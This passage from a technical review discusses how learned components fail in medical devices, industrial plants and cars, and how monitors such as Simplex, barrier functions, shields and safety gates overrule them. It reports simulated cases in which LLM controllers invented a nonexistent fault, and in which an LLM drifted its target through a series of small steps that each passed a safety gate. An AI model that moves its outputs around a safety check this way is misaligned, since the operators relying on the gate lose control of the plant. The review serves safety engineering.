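Recall was more strongly associated with the manufacturer being publicly traded (odds ratio 5.9) than with missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. But the analysis didn't adjust for sales, and a widely used device has more users who can discover a fault.

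A later study gives weaker support for the link between clinical evidence and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, and makers had recalled 43 of them. The raw recall rates resemble Lee's result, at 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. The difference shrank after they adjusted for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

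Their summary reports a higher risk for devices whose study information was missing. The estimated hazard ratio was 1.39 (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52), so the data are also compatible with no increase. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting an association as evidence if it had an 80% probability of being real.

The second study's clearest result was that makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with a physical product, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone (hazard ratio 4.45, interval 1.92 to 10.66). Some of these recalls probably had nothing to do with a learned component. Both studies started from the FDA's list and cover many of the same devices, so they are not independent confirmation of each other. Together they make a link between missing trials and recalls plausible.

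### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system that tells a surgeon where instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it. By then the system had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to a Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to those reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

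All these reports are unconfirmed. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, may duplicate one another, and cannot establish blame on their own. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. One alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and neither case had been decided by February 2026.

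Reports rose from under three a year to about 25. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would not have changed, but Reuters doesn't give the number of operations. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports, however, concern the position of the instrument, which a navigation system could get wrong without any learned component. To show that the learned component was responsible, an investigator would need the system's logs from the operations or a test of the old and new software on the same cases.

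Reports about other devices are just as hard to interpret. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports since 2021 about products on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen were claims that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the 16 and concluded that its device had missed one event, while some of the other reports involved problems with displaying the data. The company promotes the monitors' learned software as a way to cut false alerts, but acknowledges that it can misclassify real events, so filtering out false alerts risks removing true ones too.

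### Changing a device after clearance

The FDA regulates devices on the assumption that they stay largely the same once they are on sale, so a significant change generally requires a new submission. This is awkward for a learned component, whose maker may want to retrain it whenever new data come in. Since 2022, US law has let the maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes future modifications and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again, provided the device remains safe and effective.

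For example, a maker could plan to retrain a tumour detector on images from a new scanner, compare it with the old version on scans that weren't used to train either, and release it only if it misses no more tumours than the old version. Any change outside the plan follows the ordinary rules. The FDA therefore has a say before the change is made, whereas Waymo released its August 2025 software before any regulator knew how it affected driving around school buses. But the protection depends on the plan's tests. A new version could find more tumours on average and still do worse for kinds of patients who are rare in the test set.

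Only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers who did the study could not identify why so few had one.

### Who counts the errors after sale?

Device makers must report adverse events to the FDA and have a system for handling complaints. Under Section 522, the FDA can also order a maker to collect and analyse data on a device already in use. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes using this power for AI devices whose outputs raise objective concerns about consistency.

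RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device makers' associations think the existing duties are enough and oppose a separate system for AI. But the American Hospital Association sees a gap. It points out that the FDA's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and suggests adding one for cases where the patients a device serves differ from those in its training data.

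The hospitals have the better argument, because complaints depend on somebody noticing an error. Suppose drift lowers the sensitivity of the device in the table above from 90% to 80%. Among 10,000 patients, it now misses 20 cases instead of 10. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a clinician who sees one of the additional missed patients knows only that there was no alarm. Somebody can detect the drop only by finding out which patients had the disease and comparing the totals.

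In August 2026 ECRI (2026), a US non-profit that tests medical devices, extended its voluntary problem-reporting network to cover AI errors. It had asked 124 people whether they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong. About 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% weren't sure. The sample is small and probably not representative, and some of the tools were note-taking software and chatbots. The share who weren't sure is still notable, because most of the respondents were responsible for quality or safety in health care.

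On 18 November ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced an FDA contract to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in hospitals. He also urged hospitals to decide, before installing a device, who has the authority to take it offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) said in December that it will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals, publish the results on a public dashboard, and test some devices in its own laboratory. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so there are no results yet.

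Meanwhile, the FDA is working on its own rules. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime, and finishing it is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, though the health department says the agency is still recruiting and applies the same standards as before.

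Recall counts and incident reports don't include the number of patients on whom clinicians used each device. ECRI's project could supply that denominator. To measure missed cases, the project will also need those patients' eventual diagnoses. Hospitals may find these hard to provide, since a patient whose disease the software missed may be diagnosed months later at a different hospital.

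## How do learned components fail in industrial control, and what stops the failures?

A chemical plant usually has several protections before anyone adds a learned component. Conventional controllers hold each temperature, pressure and level near its set-point, the value the operators want. If a measurement strays too far, an alarm sounds, and if it strays further, a separate system shuts the plant down. An error by a learned component can therefore end in an unplanned shutdown without hurting anyone. That outcome depends on how much the component controls and whether the cause of the error also defeats the protections.

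### Advice, set-points and actuators

Some learned components only advise an operator. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives a fictional example of software that predicts a generator's failures 30 days ahead. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other US and allied agencies. It covers operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance lists only one risk for the generator software, that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure seems worse, because staff may skip an inspection when the software gives no warning.

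Some learned components choose set-points, and conventional controllers then move the valves. Such a component might raise a reactor's temperature set-point by two degrees to make more product. Engineers can limit how far and how fast it changes a set-point, but a value inside the permitted range can still be wrong for the plant's current state.

A learned component can also directly control actuators such as valves, heaters or magnets. CISA urges caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and recommends limiting such control unless a human is in the loop. A human can help only if there is time to react, which is more likely when a set-point changes every few minutes than when a valve moves every few seconds.

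According to the agencies, plants typically use predictive models close to the equipment and large language models (LLMs) in their business networks. Researchers are now testing LLMs much closer to the process.

### What goes wrong

As in hospitals, a model fitted to last year's data can become less accurate. When a reactor's catalyst loses activity or the plant changes its production process, the same valve position produces a different temperature from the one the model predicts.

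A component can also respond correctly to an incorrect reading. If a level sensor sticks at 50% while a tank fills, a controller that depends on it will leave the inlet open. CISA recommends training operators to check outputs against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses.

Plant records are also weak training data because they contain few dangerous conditions, which operators try to avoid. A controller trained only on these records must therefore estimate the cost of actions that nobody has taken. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is risky because some of the estimates will be too low, and a controller that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost will tend to pick the actions it has underestimated. One remedy is to raise the estimated cost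 of any action missing from the records.

Reinforcement learning avoids this limitation. A controller tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. But it has to try some actions before it can predict their effects, and some of these will breach the plant's limits.

LLMs can also produce a plausible explanation for something that isn't happening. In one simulation, a model diagnosed a disturbance correctly, then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not occurred. It adjusted the plant accordingly until a vessel overfilled and the plant shut down. Because the model gives reasons, an operator may find such an error harder to dismiss than a strange number.

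There is very little public information about accidents caused by learned components in industrial plants. Industrial control has no obvious counterpart to Waymo's defect reports or the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, and much of the published research uses simulated plants. The lack of known accidents is only weak evidence of safety, because companies may rarely give learned components much control, and investigators may record that a valve opened without mentioning that learned software opened it.

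### Layers of protection

Process engineers protect a plant with several layers, each of which should be able to stop an accident if the earlier ones fail. One layer is the safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, a logic unit and a device such as a shut-off valve. IEC 61511 covers these systems and applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industries. Engineers keep the safety system separate from the ordinary control system, so that a fault in one does not disable the other, and give each of its functions a safety integrity level.

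The safety instrumented system can be reliable partly because its task is simple. It might only have to close a fuel valve when the pressure exceeds a fixed limit, whereas the control system must keep the whole process running efficiently. A plant can therefore use a learned component in its control system and keep learned components out of the automatic shutdown, or trip.

Suppose a learned controller causes two dangerous pressure excursions a year. Three layers stand between an excursion and a burst vessel, with these illustrative probabilities of failure on demand:

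| Layer | Probability of failure on demand | Excursions a year that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator responding to an alarm | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Automatic trip | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

The accident rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one accident in 50,000 years. The controller itself is far less reliable than that, and its error rate still matters. If it caused an excursion every week instead of twice a year, the accident rate would rise 26-fold, to one in about 1,900 years.

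A learned component can also weaken a layer that it is not part of. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further human error. If operators began to miss half of the real alarms, the first probability would rise to 0.5 and the accident rate would be five times as high.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller, the alarm and the trip all use the same pressure sensor, and the sensor reads too low. The controller raises the pressure to correct the reading, the alarm stays silent, and the trip does nothing. Only the relief valve can still prevent an accident, because the pressure itself forces it open against a spring. If every excursion happens this way, the accident rate is 2 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻² a year, or one accident in 50 years.

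This common-cause failure makes the plant 1,000 times more dangerous, although every device is as reliable as before. Even if the sensor causes only one in 100 excursions, the rate is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, 11 times the original figure. An engineer should therefore find out which sensors, power supplies and software the layers share with the learned controller before relying on the first calculation.

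### Limits on average and limits at every step

Designers can also try to train the controller to respect the plant's limits, but the usual methods provide a weaker guarantee than a plant needs. These methods give each breach a score *c* and require the expected total score, E[Σ *c*(*x*ₜ)], to stay below a threshold, where *x*ₜ is the state of the plant at time *t*.

Suppose the threshold allows an average of one minute per batch above a temperature limit. One controller exceeds the limit for one minute in every batch. Another stays below the limit in 99 batches out of 100 but exceeds it for 100 minutes in the remaining batch. Both meet the threshold, but the second could destroy the reactor.

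A stricter method requires the plant to be within its limits at each step with a high probability, such as 99.9%. A plant that meets this requirement can still breach its limits on most days. If each step lasts one minute, the probability is exactly 99.9% at every step, and breaches are independent, the chance of a day (1,440 steps) without a breach is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24%.

A hard limit is one the plant must stay within at every step. Bloor and colleagues write that process plants typically need hard limits both during and after training, but that standard methods mostly provide limits that hold only on average, and only after training. A common shortcut is to subtract points from the controller's score for each breach. This discourages breaches but cannot rule them out, because a gain elsewhere may outweigh the penalty. A controller that learns only by trial also has to breach a limit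 before the penalty can affect it.

Some newer methods check each action beforehand and allow it only if they predict it will stay within the limits. Others make the controller aim slightly inside the true limit, leaving a margin called a back-off. Both depend on predictions, so drift in the process model can undermine them.

### Training a controller on a real cyclotron

In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) let a learned controller breach limits on real equipment and relied on other protections to contain the consequences. Injector 2 is a cyclotron, a circular particle accelerator, at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland. Several of the researchers work for Transmutex, a company that wants to use similar machines to drive nuclear reactors. Those reactors would tolerate very few beam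 interruptions.

The controller was a small neural network. About every 10 seconds it received 14 measurements, including the beam's timing and losses, and set 13 magnet currents and one accelerating voltage. The controller's score fell when the beam drifted from its reference timing or lost protons, or when the controller used the correction magnets heavily. It received a large penalty for setting off an interlock, an automatic response to an out-of-range measurement.

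The researchers trained the learned controller with a beam of 20 microamps, 1% of the current operators had used to set up the machine, so that a mistake would do little damage. They also added a two-stage interlock to the machine's standard protections. The interlock responded if the timing signals became invalid, losses passed a threshold, or the extracted current changed by more than 20%. In the first stage, the software restored the last valid settings, with a small change to avoid repeating the failure. If the beam didn't recover in time, the second stage stopped the controller until the current had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

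The team trained controllers for five configurations, which differed in how many turns the protons made before leaving the machine:

| Turns | Starting point | Hours to reliable tuning | Interlocks in training | Of these, after tuning became reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | From scratch | 4.0 | 21 | 3 |
| 73 | Trained on a model of past data | 2.3 | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | Controller for 73 turns | 5.8 | 51 | 3 |
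| 89 | From scratch | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | From scratch | 2.1 | 4 | 1 |

The 88 interlocks are what one would expect from exploration, and they show that a large penalty does not work as a hard limit. Seven of them came after the controller had learned to tune the machine reliably. The 74-turn run is the most worrying, since the configuration differed by only one turn from the one the controller had already mastered, yet it produced more than half of the interlocks. Earlier training could also be a handicap. At 89 turns, a controller trained on past data learned more slowly and less steadily than one that started from scratch. (The paper's summary table lists the successful 89-turn run as pretrained, but the text makes clear that it was not.)

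The controllers did better once they stopped learning. They ran the machine overnight in three configurations without triggering an interlock, even when the researchers occasionally disturbed the settings. At 74 turns, beam losses rose gradually during the night, and half an hour of retraining the next day brought them back down.

In a final test, Haj Tahar and colleagues raised the current to 800 microamps. The controller restored the beam within five steps each time, and the team reports no interlocks, not counting those set off by the routine that put the machine into a random state before each attempt. The result depended partly on tighter limits, because the team had narrowed the controller's range of actions and reduced its step size.

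The experiment supports using learned controllers to correct slow drift on a well-protected machine, but it doesn't show that they can replace operators. The operators needed 9 to 47 minutes to change configuration and set off 13 interlocks in four changes. The researchers caution against comparing these figures directly with the training runs, because the operators already knew the machine. They also don't claim that the controller can recover from a major hardware failure within the few seconds a reactor would allow.

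### A safety gate for a language model

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested an LLM in the set-point role on a standard simulation of a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes, the LLM proposed a purity target for each product, and a conventional controller adjusted the flows to reach the targets.

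Each proposal first had to pass a gate with no learned parts. The gate copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checked nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the copy broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted targets. The design resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller can override a complex one.

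Without the gate, when the column started far from its targets, the LLM's 95th-percentile error across runs was 2.8 times lower than that of conventional control alone. When the column was already on target and the feed changed, the LLM's error was about 10 times higher. In one test, the feed rose by 20% and the bottom product became less pure. In six of 10 runs, the LLM changed the target to match the deteriorating product. In a run that Rosenthal describes, the lighter component reached 69% of that product, against an original target of 1%.

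The gate reduced the damage but did not prevent the failure. In this test, it cut the 95th-percentile error, measured as total deviation over an hour, from 11.46 to 0.77. But it accepted all of the first small changes to the target because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted, and none of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to the original specification within the hour. Adding one instruction to the LLM's prompt eliminated the behaviour in all 10 runs.

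In the larger evaluation, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, but 534 of those blocks had little to do with the LLM. The top product's target purity of 99% was also the gate's upper limit, so even an overshoot of less than 0.1 percentage points counted as a violation. In one operating condition, the gate rejected the correct target at the first step of all 50 runs. It had no earlier target to fall back on, so the runs ended there.

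Rosenthal counts 318 of the blocks as useful because they replaced an off-target proposal with the correct target. At least 262 of these must have come from the same badly placed limit, and the gate would probably have blocked the correct target too. The simplest repair is to move the target slightly inside the limit, which is called a back-off.

The gate also had the advantage of forecasting with an exact copy of the simulated column, whereas the operator of a real plant would have only an approximate model. Most of the blocks concerned product purity, so the experiment is better evidence about how to design a gate than about how many injuries one would prevent.

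### Should a language model make safety decisions?

In voluntary guidance on operational technology (OT), CISA and its partners write that LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and LLMs can fabricate plausible but false information. They also recommend performance thresholds below which a plant reverts to non-AI control, and procedures for bypassing a failed AI system.

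*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a broad reading of that sentence. Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, gave LLMs a job that control-room operators normally do. When a simulated chemical plant raised an alarm, the model had to diagnose the cause and choose a response. It could change set-points within limits, activate prepared protective controls or order a shutdown, but not move a valve directly.

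Basic control alone let the plant reach an automatic trip in 15 of 39 test episodes, while the main model avoided a trip in all 39. It also avoided every trip after Alhazmi removed the software that checked its actions, so the checks could not explain its success. Across four model configurations, three of 156 episodes ended in a trip, each after a wrong diagnosis. In one, the model intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself. All three errors led to lost production, but each time the trip stopped the plant as intended.

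These results don't justify giving an LLM responsibility for the trip, though they make it harder to dismiss LLMs as too erratic for any supervisory role. The main model faced only 15 episodes in which basic control would have failed, and these were five scenarios, each repeated three times with different measurement noise. Even if all 15 were independent, 15 successes would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 18%, which is too high even for SIL 1. A simple table of rules also kept the plant running in all 15, although it identified the cause in only two.

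The three failures also resemble the distillation experiment. In at least two of them, the model took a series of actions that each passed the safety check but together led to a trip. Alhazmi concludes that checks should cover the plant's whole trajectory as well as individual actions.

The agencies define safety as physical safety, so it is somewhat unclear whether choosing a set-point after an alarm counts as a safety decision. Their advice is clearly right for the safety instrumented system, because no LLM has been shown to fail rarely enough for that role and a simple pressure limit is already sufficient. The simulations justify further trials for decisions made before a trip is needed, with the trip left in place and its sensors separate from those the model uses.

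## How can a simpler component overrule a learned one?

The automatic trip on a chemical reactor can be simple because it compares one pressure with one fixed limit. A fixed distance limit would not work for a car, because stopping distance depends on speed. Ten metres from a stationary lorry is plenty at walking pace, but at 15 m/s (54 km/h) the car can no longer stop in time. A protection system for the car has to calculate, many times a second, whether braking would still prevent a crash, and take over before it is too late to brake.

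In a design called runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system while the learned component controls it, and hands control to a trusted fallback before the system becomes unsafe. The safety proof then concerns only the monitor and the fallback, which can be simple enough to analyse, so nobody has to prove that the learned component is reliable.

### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs descend from Simplex, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

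Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose you have a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. You let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items. A short check then determines whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

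A control system often has no equivalent of checking that the list is in order, because nobody can say whether three degrees of steering was the correct amount. Sha's solution is to check something easier, namely whether the fallback could still cope with the state that the command would produce. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise the command gets "the benefit of doubt". One control cycle, which might last a tenth of a second, goes like this:

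1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that would result.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. If not, the fallback takes control.
5. Once the system is well clear of danger, the learned controller gets control back.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. One remedy is to require a larger safety margin for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away.

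The principle is older than its use with neural networks. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha also gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Engineers can't verify what a patient will do, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button.

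Sha says designers must verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they assumed could happen. Timing is a particular concern with neural networks because their computing time varies. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a late or crashed network couldn't delay the fallback.

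Rosenthal's safety gate for a distillation column was not protected against corruption, because the language model could change the target that the gate fell back on. If the plant's engineers had chosen a fixed target, the model could not have changed it.

### Which states are safe?

A useful safe set contains no harmful states and is invariant under the fallback, which means that if the fallback takes over inside the set, the system stays inside it. Excluding harmful states isn't enough, because a car 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 15 m/s isn't touching anything but is about to crash. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety in terms of invariance.

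The guarantee lasts because the safe set is invariant. If the system starts in the safe set, the monitor accepts only commands that keep it there, and the fallback also keeps it there, then the system never leaves, whatever the learned component outputs. Without invariance, the monitor could switch to the fallback too late for even full braking to stop the system before it hits the wall.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe set follows from school physics. A car with speed *v*, delay *L* before the brakes act and deceleration *a* needs this distance to stop:

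*vL* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 3 m before the brakes act and 18.75 m while it slows down, so it needs 21.75 m to stop. The safe set contains every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. The set is invariant under braking because the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount. When the car has slowed from 15 to 9 m/s, it has used 12 m of its 18.75 m braking distance and needs the remaining 6.75 m to stop.

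Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 23.5 m from the obstacle, and the monitor checks commands every 0.1 s. If the learned controller proposes to hold that speed, the car will be 22 m away at the next check and need 21.75 m to stop, so the monitor accepts the command. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will be 21.99 m away and need 22.29 m, so the monitor rejects the command and the car brakes.

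The same equation gives a speed limit. If the car is certain to detect obstacles at distance *D*, its highest safe speed is:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

With detection at 40 m and the same brakes, this is about 20.7 m/s, or 75 km/h.

Few systems have a safe set that can be written in one line. For simple machines, Lyapunov methods can find a region from which the fallback is certain to bring the system back to equilibrium, as Nesti and colleagues did for an inverted pendulum. This region is always smaller than the true one, so the errors are on the cautious side. Reachability analysis estimates all the states the system could reach from its current one, but the computation becomes impractical when there are many variables. For their other test system, a small rover, Nesti and colleagues used a safety envelope, which is a set of direct limits on quantities such as speed and distance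 to obstacles. An envelope is easy to write, but engineers still have to show that the fallback can keep the system within it.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex does nothing until the last safe moment and then takes over completely, which in a car would mean sudden hard braking. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function *h* of the state *x* that is zero or positive exactly when the state is in the safe set. As the system approaches the edge of the set, *h* may fall, but it has to fall more slowly the closer the system gets.

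*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form. If the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u* under a command *u*, the command has to satisfy:

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Among the commands that meet this condition, a safety filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposed command by minimising ‖*u* − *u*ₗₑₐᵣₙₑ𝒹‖². An acceptable command passes through unchanged. The function *h* is a barrier function only if the actuators can always meet the condition, in which case the system stays in the safe set.

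For the braking car, *h* can be the gap minus the stopping distance, and *u* is the car's acceleration. Working out the rate of change gives *u* ≤ (α*h* − *v*) / (*L* + *v*/*a*). At 15 m/s, the highest acceleration that the filter allows is:

| Gap | α = 1 per second | α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | +1.2 m/s² | +8.0 m/s² |
| 30 m | −2.5 m/s² | +0.6 m/s² |
| 25 m | −4.4 m/s² | −3.1 m/s² |
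| 21.75 m | −5.6 m/s² | −5.6 m/s² |

With the lower α, the car has to brake moderately at 30 m, where Simplex would not yet intervene, while the higher α lets it hold its speed there but requires sharper braking later. Both settings are safe in this model, because the brakes can deliver 6 m/s² and the filter never requires more than 5.6. The choice of α affects ride comfort.

### Shields for discrete models

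Some decisions don't vary smoothly, such as whether to change lane or open a valve. For these, engineers can build a model with a finite number of states and compute in advance which actions to forbid. The resulting filter is a shield. The computation starts with all the states that aren't harmful, *W*₀, and repeatedly removes those with no safe way forward:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = {*s* in *W*ᵢ : some action leads only to states in *W*ᵢ}

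When no more states can be removed, the remaining set *W* is invariant. While the system runs, the shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in *W*.

For example, a car on a row of cells can move up to three cells per step and change its speed by one cell per step. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, it can avoid a crash on the next move by slowing to 2. But it then has no free cells left and must still move at least one, so it crashes a step later. The first pass of the calculation removes the state with speed 2 and no free cells, and the second removes the state with speed 3 and two free cells. The shield therefore blocks the car from holding speed 3 with five free cells ahead, even though no collision would follow for another two steps.

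A shield can handle uncertainty because its model can list several possible outcomes for one action. But the model can easily become too large. Six variables with 100 values each give 10¹² states, so designers have to use a coarse model and then show that it leaves out no danger in the real system.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer with shielding or switching for vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose networks, one of the newest kinds of model.

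### Safe distances from other drivers

A stationary obstacle can't brake or change lane, but another driver can. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, handles this by assuming limits on what other drivers will do. For a car following another, the minimum distance is:

*v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*ₘᵢₙ) − *v*_f²/(2*b*ₘₐₓ)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at *b*ₘₐₓ, and that the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time ρ and then brakes at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder. A negative result counts as zero.

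If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2, *b*ₘᵢₙ = 4 and *b*ₘₐₓ = 8 m/s², the rear car must stay 25.7 m behind. For a stationary obstacle and a car that doesn't accelerate during the delay, the formula reduces to the stopping distance in the braking example. RSS has similar formulas for sideways distances and rules for giving way. If every driver follows the rules and the assumptions hold, no collision occurs. Under RSS, a driver who causes a crash by cutting in too closely is responsible for it.

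These distances depend heavily on the assumed values. Raising the rear car's assumed minimum braking from 4 m/s² to 6 m/s² cuts the required distance from 25.7 m to 15 m. RSS also covers people hidden behind parked vehicles by assuming a maximum speed at which they might emerge. It would determine whether the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica was going too fast, but the answer would depend on how fast a child was assumed to run. No proof can establish which assumptions are reasonable, although RSS at least requires people to state them.

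### What if the car never detects the obstacle?

All these methods assume that the monitor has correct information about the state of the system. If it gets its list of obstacles from the same network that missed the lorry, it will calculate that the road is clear. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by giving the monitor its own, unlearned way to detect obstacles.

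The first step was to reduce the monitor's task. A driving system needs to know what an object is in order to predict how it will move, but a monitor only needs to know how far away the object is and which part of the road it blocks. Leaving out classification also removes a known source of error. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

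The detector uses lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It goes up each vertical column of laser points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. The slope changes little along a road, so a change of more than 10 degrees indicates an obstacle. If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the change must be at least 45 degrees somewhere, and detection is certain. The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) turned this geometry into a simple bound, under which detection of an obstacle at distance *x* is certain if its height *y* satisfies:

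*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the required height was under half a metre at every distance up to 75 m. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the bound to air taxis.

While the car drives, the monitor compares the obstacles it has detected with those the network has detected. If the network has missed one that the car could hit before stopping, the monitor applies the brakes. It also limits the car's speed using the formula from the braking example. In the team's simulation, the lidar had a range of 100 m, but the monitor was guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.75 m high only within about 21 m. With strong brakes (7.5 m/s²), that limited the car to 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h.

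Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations with different speeds and starting distances. When they made the network miss the obstacle, the car with the monitor had the same outcomes below the speed limit as a car that braked from the start. Above the limit, it crashed more often than the car that braked immediately, as the theory would suggest. Their calculation assumed a computing delay of 10 ms, but they measured up to 38 ms for obstacle detection alone. Correcting this would lower the speed limit by only about 0.3 m/s.

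They also tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. An automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found those too. The comparison had failed to confirm them mostly because the labels were larger than the objects. This is encouraging, but many of the labels mark the same vehicle in successive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

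The mathematical guarantee is also limited, because it covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground but not the later steps that filter out noise and group the points into objects. A filter that removes false detections could in principle remove a real one.

### Letting the learned component try again

The safety layer in Perception Simplex can only brake, and it can't detect whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane, so the car stops for obstacles it could have passed. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) describes a design meant to avoid these unnecessary stops by passing information in both directions.

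When the learned layer proposes an action that fails the safety check, the safety layer first sends back the constraint that the action violated, such as the position of a missed obstacle. The learned layer then proposes another action. If this one passes, the car carries it out; otherwise, the safety layer uses its own safe action.

The first theorem in the paper states that the algorithm always returns an action that satisfies the safety constraints. It depends on three assumptions:

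- **Sound verification:** any action that passes the check really does satisfy the constraints. The check may reject good actions, but it never passes a bad one.
- **A safe set of states:** the system starts in a set of states where the safety layer always has an action that satisfies the constraints and leads to another state in the set.
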